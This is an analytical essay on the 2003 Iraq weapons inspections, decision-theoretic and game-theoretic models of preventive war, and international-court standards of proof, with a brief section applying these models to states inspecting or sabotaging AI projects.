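The inspectors' clearest discovery was that a missile Iraq had declared, the Al Samoud 2, could fly further than the 150 kilometres the Security Council allowed. Iraq disputed this but gave way, and the inspectors had supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles by the time they left. In his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), Blix called this the first substantial disarmament since the mid-1990s. Inspectors also found some empty chemical warheads and a small amount of a mustard gas ingredient. They found no mobile weapons laboratories or underground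 weapons plants, and they ran out of time to establish whether Iraq's drones could spread chemical or biological agents.

The unresolved questions were about quantities. The table compares what Iraq told the inspectors with what they could confirm. The figures come from the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003) and from Arms Control Today.

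| Item | Iraq's account | What inspectors could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | 19,500 used up in the war with Iran | An air force document listed 13,000, leaving about 1,000 tonnes of agent unexplained |
| Anthrax | 8,500 litres made, all destroyed in 1991 | Little evidence of the amount made and no convincing evidence of its destruction |
| VX nerve agent | A few tonnes of poor quality, never put into weapons | Signs of higher purity and of use in weapons |
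| R-400 biological bombs | 157 destroyed in 1991 | Remains of 128 dug up; amount of agent unknown |

In June 2003, after the invasion, Blix said in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) that neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the list of items unaccounted for. He also warned against concluding that a weapon existed merely because nobody could account for it. Iraq had declared almost all the weapons that inspectors destroyed in the 1990s, and inspectors had made no significant find of hidden weapons for many years. Blix left open whether this was because Iraq had destroyed the rest or because it had hidden them well.

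### What happened at the sites that governments named

Foreign intelligence services told the inspectors what they suspected and where to look, so the inspections tested the secret evidence unusually directly. Blix told the Security Council of one success, in which inspectors found documents in a private home, mainly about enriching uranium with lasers. The documents concerned work from before 1991, and the IAEA said they did not change its conclusions. Other tips led to sites with no banned items. Some of these sites held conventional munitions, and Blix inferred that Iraq moved ordinary arms around the country and that such movements need not involve banned weapons.

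Blix applied the same reasoning to part of Powell's speech. Powell had shown satellite pictures of trucks at a munitions depot, and American analysts had identified the trucks as chemical decontamination vehicles clearing the site before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could as easily have been routine.

Defectors' reports did not lead inspectors to weapons either. One exile, Adnan al-Haideri, said he had applied hard, easily decontaminated epoxy coatings at sites intended for weapons development. Inspectors had visited some of these sites in the early 1990s, and Kelley writes that they found the sites harmless when they returned. UNMOVIC teams looking for mobile biological laboratories found food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. The IAEA visited buildings that satellite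 images had shown to be new or rebuilt since 1998 and found no sign of nuclear work.

The inspections gave at least some reason to doubt the intelligence that had prompted them. A few empty sites alone would have been weak evidence, because Iraq could have moved what was there. But inspectors came unannounced, and in several cases they could identify what the suspicious object really was. How much this should have lowered suspicion depends on how likely inspectors were to find weapons that did exist.

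Governments might have held back their best leads to protect their sources. The IAEA repeatedly asked for information it could act on, and said that it received only a limited amount, even after the supply increased towards the end. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. Kelley claims that American agencies had helped generously in 1991 but that this time officials silenced them, and that other governments were more forthcoming. He took part in these events and is defending his own team, but the IAEA's complaint supports him on the shortage of leads.

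### The problem of proving a negative

The Council had required Iraq to hand over any remaining weapons or give convincing evidence that they were gone, so under Resolution 1441 Iraq could be in breach even if the inspectors found no weapons. Blix accepted that providing this evidence might be hard for Iraq in some cases, but told the Council that it was "not the task of the inspectors to find" it. Iraq's 12,000-page declaration of December 2002 repeated much of what Iraq had said before. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that most of the open issues remained open for lack of documents, witnesses or physical remains.

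*Iraq* (Squassoni 2003), a briefing for the US Congress a week before the war, described two standards for judging Iraq's compliance. Some people considered Iraq non-compliant unless it had proved its compliance, while others wanted proof that it was making weapons. According to the briefing, sceptics of inspection thought that obstruction meant Iraq was hiding something, that cooperation gave little assurance, and that finding nothing showed the limits of inspection. An inspection cannot convince someone who reasons this way that a country is innocent.

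Squassoni called proving a negative a "logically impossible task", which is true if the proof must leave no doubt, but countries have met a lower standard. South Africa persuaded the world that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons by cooperating fully with IAEA inspectors for two years, and Blix cited it to Iraq as an example. ElBaradei also expected to reach a conclusion about Iraq, with what his agency called "a degree of uncertainty", but the Council never said how much uncertainty it would accept.

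In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons, together with records that could have confirmed their destruction. In early 2003 Iraqi crews dug up the remains of R-400 bombs while inspectors watched, and the liquid in two of them tested positive for anthrax. This supported Iraq's claim to have destroyed the bombs, but could not show how much anthrax it had originally made. Iraq also offered to measure how much anthrax and how much of a VX ingredient it had poured into the ground twelve years earlier, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that this was possible. Blix thought the best remaining evidence would come from people who had taken part in the destruction. Iraq named 83 such people for the chemical weapons alone, but the inspectors left before they could interview more than a handful.

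### The cheater's dilemma

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from captured Iraqi records, explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) why Iraq did not open everything at once if it had no weapons. She argues that its leaders had trapped themselves, because revealing more about past weapons made the Council less likely to lift sanctions, while continuing to deny also kept the sanctions in place.

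The problem began in 1991, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programmes, argued that Iraq should declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about. Iraq destroyed the rest and hid the evidence. Inspectors trusted Iraq less each time they caught it in a lie and it admitted a little more.

Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995 and began telling UN inspectors and American intelligence officers what he knew. The regime locked its hidden weapons documents in a henhouse on his farm and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. In a later review, the CIA judged this "a genuine attempt to come clean" while saving face. At the time, however, the documents showed more biological weapons work than the UN had suspected, and analysts concluded that Iraq was a skilled deceiver that confessed only under pressure.

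Braut-Hegghammer also argues that Iraqi officials feared an unpredictable Saddam Hussein would punish them for disclosures, even ones he had authorised. In an abstract for an Oxford talk, Braut-Hegghammer says that in 2002 and 2003 the regime had far more trouble making its subordinates cooperate than outsiders realised. The regime also feared that any new admission of past deception would strengthen the case for war.

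*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a scholarly chapter on the same records, accepts the dilemma but argues that she blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, because Iraq had no reason to expect a reward for honesty. Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, rejected the idea in 1997 that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and a year later Congress made regime change official policy. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". American leaders had domestic reasons for refusing sanctions relief, but the threat worked badly because compliance would not have ended it.

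Iraq also had a motive for secrecy that did not depend on having weapons. The Special Security Organization, which had hidden weapons in 1991, also protected Saddam Hussein from coups. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) summarises research by Gregory Koblentz, who argues that fully accounting for the earlier deception would have exposed this organisation to inspectors. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams of the 1990s, and the United States had supported an attempted coup.

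The captured records also explain one of Powell's most effective exhibits, intercepted orders to clean up a site before inspectors came. Iraqi officials feared that the inspectors would detect residue from a programme that had ended long before and mistake it for evidence of an active one. Americans who heard the intercepts thought the Iraqis were hiding weapons.

### Did Saddam Hussein want Iran to think he was armed?

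An older explanation, on which Shlegeris partly relied, is that Saddam Hussein deliberately kept people guessing to deter Iran. According to Helfont, this explanation came largely from the FBI agent who interrogated Saddam after his capture and heard him say that he feared an Iranian invasion. In a US government study, an Iraqi general then called the policy "deterrence by doubt".

The evidence that Saddam Hussein was bluffing Iran has since weakened. The general later withdrew the claim and said that Western press reports had influenced him. Helfont writes that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and that for a decade Iraq had publicly denied having the weapons. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his leadership that nothing was left, "not even one screw". *Sanctions with Inspectors* allows for a short period after the 1991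 war when he wanted to keep the option of rebuilding, but finds no new evidence that he was bluffing Iran. Archives cannot rule out a motive that he kept to himself, and his fear of Iran was real. Still, the cheater's dilemma explains more of what Iraq did, including its repeated denials, which are hard to reconcile with a bluff.

A ruler who is bluffing can end the crisis by dropping the bluff, but one in the cheater's dilemma expects to be punished for confessing. The governments threatening him would therefore have to make confessing safer than staying silent.

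### Could the inspectors have been trusted, and given more time?

Critics had good reasons to distrust inspection. Before 1991 Iraq ran a large secret nuclear programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared reactors, and ElBaradei later compared the agency of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". In 2002, however, inspectors could enter any site without notice, which they could not do before 1991. American intelligence had also missed most of the nuclear programme, so its record was no reason to prefer it to inspection. The critics' objection is stronger for biological weapons. Inspectors with wide powers worked in Iraq for four years before they uncovered the full biological programme in 1995, with help from a defector.

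Supporters of the war also said that Iraq cooperated only because an army was gathering on its borders. Some Council members attributed its recent steps entirely to the threat of force, according to the United Nations summary of the 7 March meeting. Blix largely agreed, saying that outside pressure might well explain the improved access, and he assumed that the pressure would continue. The threat therefore achieved something that years of sanctions had not, although it also made Iraqi leaders more afraid of how a confession might be used.

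The hardest objection to giving the inspectors more time is that the military pressure on Iraq could not last. More than 200,000 American and British troops were in the region by March, and their governments could not keep them there indefinitely. Blix said that he needed "months", rather than weeks or years, to resolve the main remaining tasks. The IAEA's estimate implied that it could reach a conclusion on the nuclear charge, the gravest one, by about mid-June, which was a limited delay. For anthrax and VX, waiting might not have produced an answer, because the records no longer existed. The Council would then have had to rely on permanent monitoring to detect any new production. Nobody knows whether Iraq would have tolerated monitors after the troops left.

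The inspectors never got a decision on their timetable. Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that he presented his programme of remaining work on 19 March, the day after his staff left Iraq.

Scholars disagree about whether more findings would have changed minds in Washington. In a debate on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, one side attributes the war to uncertainty, because after September 2001 the United States wanted incontrovertible evidence of disarmament and could not get it. A critic replies that the administration was already convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. Kelley's experience fits the critic's view better. He asked a contact at the US mission in Vienna why the inspectors' results were not reaching policymakers, and the contact advised him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you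 have to say". Congress had voted to authorise force almost seven weeks before the inspectors began work, so Bush did not need its approval again after they reported.

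## Can it be rational to act against a suspect who may be innocent?

When the inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, they had found no active weapons programme but could not rule one out. A government in that position takes a risk if it acts, because the suspect may be innocent, and also if it waits for proof, because the suspicion may be true. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a simple rule for comparing the two risks.

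Let p be the probability that a suspected project is dangerous, and L the loss if it is dangerous and nobody stops it. Let e be the share of that loss that acting would avert, and C the cost of acting, including harm to people in the target country. Leaving the project alone brings an expected loss of pL. Acting costs C for certain and still leaves an expected loss of p(1 − e)L, because the action may not fully work. Acting is therefore better when C is smaller than peL, or in other words when:

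p > C/(eL)

Suppose that C is 10, L is 100 and e is 0.8. The threshold is then 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. Under this rule, a government that put the probability of danger just above 12.5 per cent would be right to act, even though the suspect was almost seven times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. The rule therefore allows action against a suspect who is probably innocent if the feared loss is large enough compared with the cost of acting.

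If L rises to 10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to 0.125 per cent, or one in 800. An analyst who initially put the chance that the project was dangerous at 50 per cent would need evidence about 800 times more probable if the project was harmless than if it was dangerous before the rule favoured leaving it alone. Few real investigations produce evidence that strong, so the decision depends almost entirely on L, which is a forecast of a disaster that has not happened, often made by people who already suspect the project. Someone who exaggerates L a hundredfold lowers the threshold a hundredfold without saying anything false about the suspect.

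### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind reported the best-known official statement of this reasoning, which he attributes to Dick Cheney. In *The One Percent Doctrine*, a PBS NewsHour interview about his book of the same name, Suskind describes a White House briefing in November 2001. Tenet, the CIA director, told Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney replied that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was not about "finding a preponderance of evidence".

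The quotation comes from Suskind's account of a closed meeting. Suskind thinks the doctrine was a standard that shaped the administration's actions for years, and The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* says it separated analysis from action and made suspicion alone enough to justify action. But Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a review of Suskind's book, notes that the administration obviously did not react to every 1 per cent threat as if it were certain.

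Taken literally, the doctrine justifies much more drastic action than the threshold rule does. If a loss of 10,000 has a 1 per cent probability and an action would avert 80 per cent of it, the rule justifies accepting a loss of up to 80 to act. Treating the same probability as a certainty justifies accepting up to 8,000. A 1 per cent chance of a terrorist nuclear bomb is a good reason to find and question the scientists, but it takes far more to justify a war.

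The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006), in *Who's Counting*, accepts that people are sometimes right to act on a chance below 1 per cent, as when doctors vaccinate patients against diseases they are much less likely than that to catch. He contrasts this with a doctor who orders chemotherapy for a woman with a sore throat and fatigue because the chance of cancer is at least 1 per cent and more tests would take too long. Vaccines are cheap and safe and chemotherapy is neither, so the same probability can justify vaccination but not chemotherapy.

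### Why very large stakes do not settle the matter

Advocates of coercing AI projects often put L at human extinction, which would reduce the threshold to almost nothing if acting could not itself cause a catastrophe. But if a strike has a probability q of starting a war as bad as the disaster the government wants to prevent, the expected harm from acting includes qL. This harm grows with L, so the threshold cannot fall below q/e however large L becomes. If e is 0.8, a q of 1 per cent gives a floor of 1.25 per cent, and a q of 10 per cent gives a floor of 12.5 per cent, the same threshold as in the first example. Between nuclear-armed states, the probability of escalation therefore matters as much as the probability that the project is dangerous.

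Many suspects would also pass a very low bar. Paulos objects that people could mistake a huge number of threats for a 1 per cent danger. If fifty projects each had a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, a government that attacked them all would hit, on average, 99 harmless projects for each dangerous one. That alone does not refute the rule, since a big enough loss could outweigh even this many false positives. But the risks of acting also add up. If each attack had an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a catastrophic war, fifty attacks would have about a 40 per cent chance of starting at least one, the same as the chance that at least one of the projects was dangerous. Other governments could also apply the rule, and the attacker's own projects might pass their threshold.

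Finally, governments usually underestimate C. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, the political scientist David Lake (2010) criticises explanations of the Iraq war that leave out the cost of governing a country after defeating it. In a later essay on Duck of Minerva, he writes that the Bush administration judged the war's effectiveness only by whether it would remove Saddam Hussein and did not consider the anarchy that followed. He suspects this was partly deliberate, because a realistic estimate would have lost the war much of its public support. If so, the people who decide whether the threshold has been met also have a motive to set it too low.

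The table shows how far each correction moves the threshold.

| Situation | C | L | e | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 10 | 100 | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Loss a hundred times larger | 10 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.125% |
| The same, with a 1% risk of an equally bad war | 110 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.4% |
| First example, true cost four times higher | 40 | 100 | 0.8 | 50% |
| First example, action half as effective | 10 | 100 | 0.4 | 25% |

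### What waiting for an inspection is worth

The rule so far assumes that a government must act now or never, but it can often gather more evidence first. Suppose that inspectors find nothing 30 per cent of the time when a programme exists, and 95 per cent of the time when it does not, with a false alarm in the other 5 per cent. A clean result is therefore 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32, times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not. Multiplying the odds of guilt by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A 50 per cent suspicion, or odds of one to one, falls to 24 per cent after one clean inspection and to 9 per cent after a second independent one. An incriminating result would raise the same 50 per cent suspicion to 93 per cent.

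This information is worth having only if it could change the decision. With the threshold at 12.5 per cent, one clean inspection does not change it, because the suspicion is still 24 per cent. Two clean inspections, which happen in about half of all cases, bring the suspicion below the threshold. The government then avoids the loss from acting, set at 10, but accepts a small risk of ignoring a real programme, a loss of 80. The gain is 0.496 × 10 − 0.045 × 80, or about 1.4, where 0.045 is the probability that a programme exists and both inspections miss it. If the true loss from acting is 40 rather than 10, a single inspection is worth 0.625 × 40 − 0.15 × 80, or 13. Inspections are therefore most valuable before the most destructive actions, and a government that underestimates the losses from war will also underestimate the value of checking first.

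Very large stakes have the opposite effect. At a threshold of 0.125 per cent, a country under a 50 per cent suspicion would need six independent clean inspections in a row to be left alone. An innocent country would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least one of them.

Delay also carries risks, since a real programme may be finished, dispersed or buried deeper while inspectors work. In the first example, the gain of 1.4 disappears if waiting reduces the share of the loss that acting can avert from 80 to 77 per cent. When acting itself causes a loss of 40, waiting for one inspection is worthwhile unless that share falls to about 43 per cent. In Iraq, the extra two to three months that the IAEA wanted would have added little nuclear danger, and the greater burden was keeping an invasion force waiting in the region.

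These calculations also assume that the inspections are independent, meaning that a programme that escapes the first is no more likely to escape the second. Repeated inspections are often not independent. If both teams work from the same list of addresses and the programme is somewhere else, the second clean result adds almost nothing and the suspicion stays at about 24 per cent. The accused may also learn from the first visit what inspectors look for. UNMOVIC's hundreds of inspections in Iraq were therefore not hundreds of separate pieces of evidence, but the inspectors also sampled rivers and searched purchasing records, and these methods would probably not have missed the same things. The same applies to evidence of guilt, so three reports that all come from one defector should count roughly as one.

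### Debs and Monteiro on mistaken preventive war

A real government decides whether to arm partly by guessing what its enemies will do. The analysis so far has left this out by treating the suspect as passive, with a fixed probability of guilt. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can include it.

Fearon shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlement to a costly and risky fight. Rational governments should therefore reach one unless something prevents them. One obstacle is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Another is that neither side can reliably promise not to exploit power it will gain later.

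In the version by the Yale political scientists Alexandre Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, which summarises a model they published in full in 2014, the shift in power is something a state chooses to bring about. There are two players, a strong state (the deterrer) and a weaker one (the target). They move in this order:

1. The target secretly decides whether to invest in a weapons programme, which is costly and will change the balance of power only after some time.
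2. The deterrer receives a noisy signal. It may detect a programme, but if it sees nothing, the target may have no programme or may have hidden one.
3. The deterrer decides whether to attack before any weapons could be ready.
4. If the target has invested and the deterrer has not attacked, the target becomes more powerful.

If the deterrer could see everything the target did, there would be no war, however large the possible shift in power. The deterrer could credibly threaten to attack any programme that was dangerous enough, so the target would gain nothing by starting one.

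Secrecy removes this protection. If the deterrer attacked only programmes it had detected, the target might risk arming in secret. If the deterrer always attacked when it detected nothing, the target would not waste money on arming, and the deterrer would then have no reason to attack. Neither policy is stable, so the target arms with some probability and the deterrer sometimes attacks without having detected anything. Some of those attacks hit a state that is not arming. Game Theory 101's *The Iraq War*, a short teaching page, calls this outcome "accidental preventive war" and adds that applying this explanation to Iraq assumes US intelligence on the Iraqi programme was insufficient.

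A simplified version with the earlier numbers shows why better weapons can produce more of these mistakes. Suppose the deterrer detects half of all secret programmes and never raises a false alarm. When it detects nothing, the probability it still assigns to a secret programme must equal the threshold C/(eL), because it would always attack above that level and never below it. With C at 10, L at 100 and an attack that averts 40 per cent of the loss, the threshold is 25 per cent. The target then arms 40 per cent of the time, and three in four attacks launched without detection hit an innocent state.

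If the attack instead averts 80 per cent of the loss, the target is more afraid to arm and does so only 22 per cent of the time. But the threshold also falls, to 12.5 per cent, so seven in eight attacks launched when no programme has been detected are mistakes. A more effective threat deters more real programmes, so a suspect about whom nothing definite is known is more likely to be innocent. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general result, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

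They use the model to explain both the timing of the Iraq war and the choice of target. The September 11 attacks reduced American leaders' trust that their agencies would detect a threat in time, and made the consequences of missing one seem worse. These leaders expected to defeat Iraq easily because the coalition had done so in 1991. North Korea could inflict heavy damage on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, and a North Korean bomb would have changed less, since American options there were already limited. This gives the security school, which attributes the war to fear of Iraqi weapons, an answer to why Washington did not attack North Korea instead.

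The same reasoning does not always favour force. Debs and Monteiro opposed a preventive strike on Iran because some facilities were near cities or deep underground and the programme would probably continue, perhaps faster, after an attack. They also insist that explaining the Iraq war is different from defending it. By their account, American military dominance and great fear of an Iraqi bomb made the war attractive but also made it more likely to be a mistake.

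### Lake's reply

Lake agrees with much of this, including the effect of September 11 and the contrast with North Korea, but denies that uncertainty was the problem. He writes that "certainly everyone in the administration was absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. They acted as if they had full information, but the information was wrong. He thinks the explanation must come from psychology, especially from how each side formed what he calls "self-deluding beliefs". The Bush administration saw Saddam Hussein as uniquely evil, and so would not have trusted any promise from him.

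Debs and Monteiro answer that American officials could not tell whether Iraq was arming and feared finding out too late. They concede that the administration demanded exceptionally strong evidence that the weapons did not exist. They argue that more than Bush's own biases was involved, citing the broad political support for the war and the continuing dispute over whether Al Gore, his opponent in the 2000 election, would also have invaded.

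One commenter on Lake's essay, who had written a book on how leaders decide to intervene, thought Gore might well have stayed out of Iraq. Gore regarded rebuilding the country as an essential part of any war there and would have counted its cost from the start, whereas Bush disdained nation-building and left it out. A commentary in Washington Monthly argues almost the opposite: occupying and democratising Iraq was part of the plan from the outset, and the model does not explain why anyone thought this worth the cost. Both objections concern C, the cost of war, which Debs and Monteiro define as whatever officials believed it to be.

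Their explanation is also hard to test, because it allows the feared loss to be as large as the officials thought it was. By March 2003 the inspectors' results should have reduced a reasonable person's suspicion, especially about nuclear weapons. An official who still chose war may have ignored the results, as Lake would expect, or may have feared an Iraqi bomb so much that even a small remaining suspicion was enough, and the decision alone does not show which. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that their framework cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so momentous.

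How officials treated the inspections is better evidence. A government that is uncertain and open to changing its mind should want to know the inspectors' findings, so Kelley's account of officials who did not want to hear them favours Lake. Even if Lake is right about 2003, the model remains useful because it shows that a government could still attack an innocent country if its intelligence agency had no biases.

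### When a weak state gains from ambiguity

Secrecy looks harmful in Debs and Monteiro's model, because nobody arms or attacks under perfect transparency. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that secrecy can reduce arming. In its model, a weak state may try to acquire advanced weapons, and the attempt may fail. The weak state then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A strong state, which has made no prior promises, decides whether to attack.

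The strong state's leader can be one of three types. A dove never wants to attack in the situations the model focuses on, and a hawk attacks whether or not the weak state is armed. An opportunist attacks an unarmed state but is normally deterred by an armed one. There is also a small chance that the weak state's ruler would share weapons with terrorists. If the strong state became sure of this, it would be more inclined to attack an armed state than an unarmed one.

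If an inspection finds no weapons, an opportunist learns that it is safe to attack. A weak state therefore has a strong reason to arm if inspections always reveal the truth. If nobody inspects, some opportunists hold back for fear of weapons that may not exist, and the weak state has less need to build any. Every type of strong state is better off with ambiguity than with full disclosure when weapons are expensive enough, but still cheap enough to tempt a state that could not hide its weakness. When weapons are cheaper than that range, some opportunists prefer disclosure, because ambiguity no longer prevents enough arming to make up for the mistakes they make under uncertainty.

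The weak state does not always gain from ambiguity about its weapons. Doubt protects an unarmed state from the more cautious opportunists, but it exposes an armed one to bolder opportunists who would have stayed away had they known about the weapons. Which effect is larger depends on how many potential attackers of each kind there are. An armed weak state may still not dare to reveal its weapons, since the strong state could take the announcement as a sign that the weak state's ruler is the dangerous type.

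Baliga and Sjöström use Saddam Hussein as an example of a ruler who practised "deterrence by doubt". Later research has weakened that reading of Iraq, but their general argument does not depend on it. An inspection that finds no weapons protects a weak state only if the strong state can be trusted not to exploit what it learns. They also find that a demand for inspections can encourage arming, because a weak state has more reason to arm if it expects inspectors to reveal its weakness. For very expensive weapons, they accept the ordinary view that openness is better, because a state would still choose not to arm even if it could not hide its weakness.

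### If the suspect were an AI project

These models assume that there are two unified states, that one makes a yes-or-no decision to build a weapon, and that both understand the weapon's effects. Everyone knew what a nuclear bomb would do, even if Iraq's weapons were hard to find. With AI, a government has to estimate both the probability that a project is doing what it suspects and the probability that this would lead to disaster. Suppose inspectors proved beyond doubt that a company had automated all its research, and the chance that this would end in catastrophe was 10 per cent. The combined probability would be 10 per cent, still below the threshold in the first example, and further inspection of the building would not necessarily raise it. People who disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous will therefore disagree about coercion even when they accept the same intelligence about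 a project.

The time available may also be much shorter. In the debate over MAIM, estimates of how long fully automated research would take to produce superintelligence range from days to years. Several inspections could be worthwhile if it took years, but if it took days, it might be too late by the end of the second inspection for an attack to prevent much of the loss. Governments therefore have a reason to arrange inspections long before any suspicion arises.

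Low-cost covert action also lowers the threshold. Sabotage that costs 1 and averts only 20 per cent of a loss of 100 becomes worthwhile at a suspicion of 5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the strike in the first example. An attacker that expects its sabotage to go untraced may also leave retaliation out of its cost estimate. In the Debs and Monteiro model, lower costs make mistaken attacks more likely, so states might sabotage many harmless AI projects before bombing one.

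Ambiguity would protect an AI developer less than it protects the weak state in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where finished weapons can repel an attacker. Under MAIM, rivals attack an unfinished project because they believe it is close to success, so a developer that exaggerated its progress would invite sabotage. Exaggeration could help only if rivals thought its existing systems could already hurt them. A state far behind might still refuse inspections to avoid revealing its weakness.

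The developer may not know whether its own project is dangerous either. In the Debs and Monteiro model, the target knows whether it is arming and wants the result that the deterrer fears. This describes a government trying to gain power over its rivals through AI, but a developer about to lose control of its system would suffer from the disaster like everyone else. Showing that developer the evidence might persuade it to stop with very little harm done, if the accusing government were willing to reveal it.

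## What standard of proof do law and ethics ask before coercion?

When a government weighs the harm of acting against the loss it fears, it estimates both itself. Rules of evidence limit that freedom by specifying who must supply the evidence (the burden of proof), how strong it must be (the standard of proof) and sometimes who decides whether it is strong enough.

The UN Charter bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Britain argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's authorisation for the 1991 Gulf War. On 7 March 2003 the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised Blair that this argument would hold only with "hard evidence of non-compliance and non-cooperation", and that the inspectors' views would be highly significant. Ten days later he told Parliament that the war was lawful, after Blair's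 office had assured him in writing that Iraq was in further breach. Chilcot's inquiry found it unclear on what basis Blair had decided that Iraq was in breach.

### Corfu Channel and the use of inference

In its first case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, had to rule on facts that were hidden from one side. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain had no access to Albania's coastal posts or archives, so it had little direct proof of who was responsible.

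Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but offered the International Court of Justice (1949) no evidence. It argued more seriously that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia. Kovacic, a naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions. The judges ruled that this did not prove the ships had laid them off Albania, and they treated what he had heard from others as mere allegation. They wrote that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached.

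Britain won on a narrower claim, that Albania must at least have known about the mines. The judges held that a state's control of its territory neither proves that it knows everything that happens there nor shifts the burden of proof to it. But that control often keeps the victim from getting direct evidence, so the judges allowed the victim to rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

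Albania had watched the channel closely and fired at passing ships. It protested when Britain later swept the mines, but never protested that someone had laid them, and it opened no investigation. The Court sent experts to the coast to test whether lookouts could have missed the minelayers. On a moonless night, the experts could see and hear a small, blacked-out motor ship from one of the Albanian posts. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying, and by eleven votes to five they held it responsible for the explosions.

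Outsiders also had to reason from Iraq's behaviour, because Iraq controlled the sites. But in the Corfu Channel case, the facts led to a single conclusion, and neutral experts had tested the main alternative on site. Iraq's secrecy had other possible explanations, including Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup, and by March 2003 the IAEA had found a well-documented innocent explanation for the aluminium tubes. The inference that Iraq had an active nuclear programme left plenty of room for reasonable doubt.

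Iraq's legal position was worse than Albania's in one respect. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to account for its weapons, a burden that control of territory alone would not have created. Iraq's failure to do so could show that it had breached the resolution, but not that the weapons existed.

The judges also ruled that a state may not collect its proof by force. Britain had swept the channel against Albania's wishes, and argued that it did so partly to secure the mines as evidence before anyone removed them. The Court unanimously found that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, and reasoned that a right to intervene for evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states. The judges nevertheless relied on the mines found in the sweep as evidence.

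### Oil Platforms and suggestive evidence

Two weeks after Powell showed satellite pictures to the Security Council, American lawyers were showing similar ones to the International Court of Justice. The case concerned two American attacks on Iranian oil platforms during the Iran-Iraq War. The first came in October 1987, after a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The second came in April 1988, after the American warship Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine. The United States claimed self-defence both times. Iran denied responsibility and suggested that Iraq had fired the missile and might have laid the mine.

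The International Court of Justice (2003) ruled in November, eight months after the invasion of Iraq. The table shows how the judges assessed the main evidence that Iran was responsible.

| American evidence | The judges' assessment |
|---|---|
| Satellite pictures of alleged Iranian missile sites | Not clear enough to show missile equipment |
| A Kuwaiti officer who saw the missile overhead | Testified ten years later; saw neither the launch nor the impact; the Arabic text of his statement gave no direction of flight |
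| Evidence about other missiles fired at Kuwait | "Suggestive, but no more" |
| A threat by Iran's president three months earlier | Does not show that Iran made any later attack |
| Shipping and defence publications that blamed Iran | Second-hand, with unknown original sources |
| Mines found near the warship's route, with serial numbers matching Iranian ones | "Highly suggestive, but not conclusive" |

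The United States had used force, so it had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and its defence would fail if the evidence was insufficient. The judges did not ask whether Iran or Iraq was the likelier culprit. They also found that the incidents up to the first American attack on 19 October 1987, including the missile strike on the Sea Isle City, were not grave enough to count as an armed attack, even taken together and even if Iran was behind all of them. The American lawyers had asked for "a measure of discretion" in judging what national security required. The judges replied that necessity in self-defence is a "strict and objective" requirement that leaves no room for discretion.

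Iran did not win either, because the judges found no breach of the commercial treaty under which it had sued. Higgins (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, agreed with that result but criticised her colleagues for never stating what standard of proof they were applying. They gave fifteen paragraphs to the uncertain missile evidence and one to the mine evidence, which she thought "on any test rather weighty". Without a stated standard, she wrote, nobody could know why the mine evidence had fallen short.

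Powell's speech contained several of the same kinds of evidence, including unclear pictures and reports with a common origin. He told the Council that four sources had described Iraq's mobile biological laboratories. The claim rested mainly on one of them, an Iraqi defector in Germany codenamed Curveball, whom American analysts had not been able to question. The judges in Oil Platforms repeated a warning from an earlier case that many reports from a single source are worth no more than that source.

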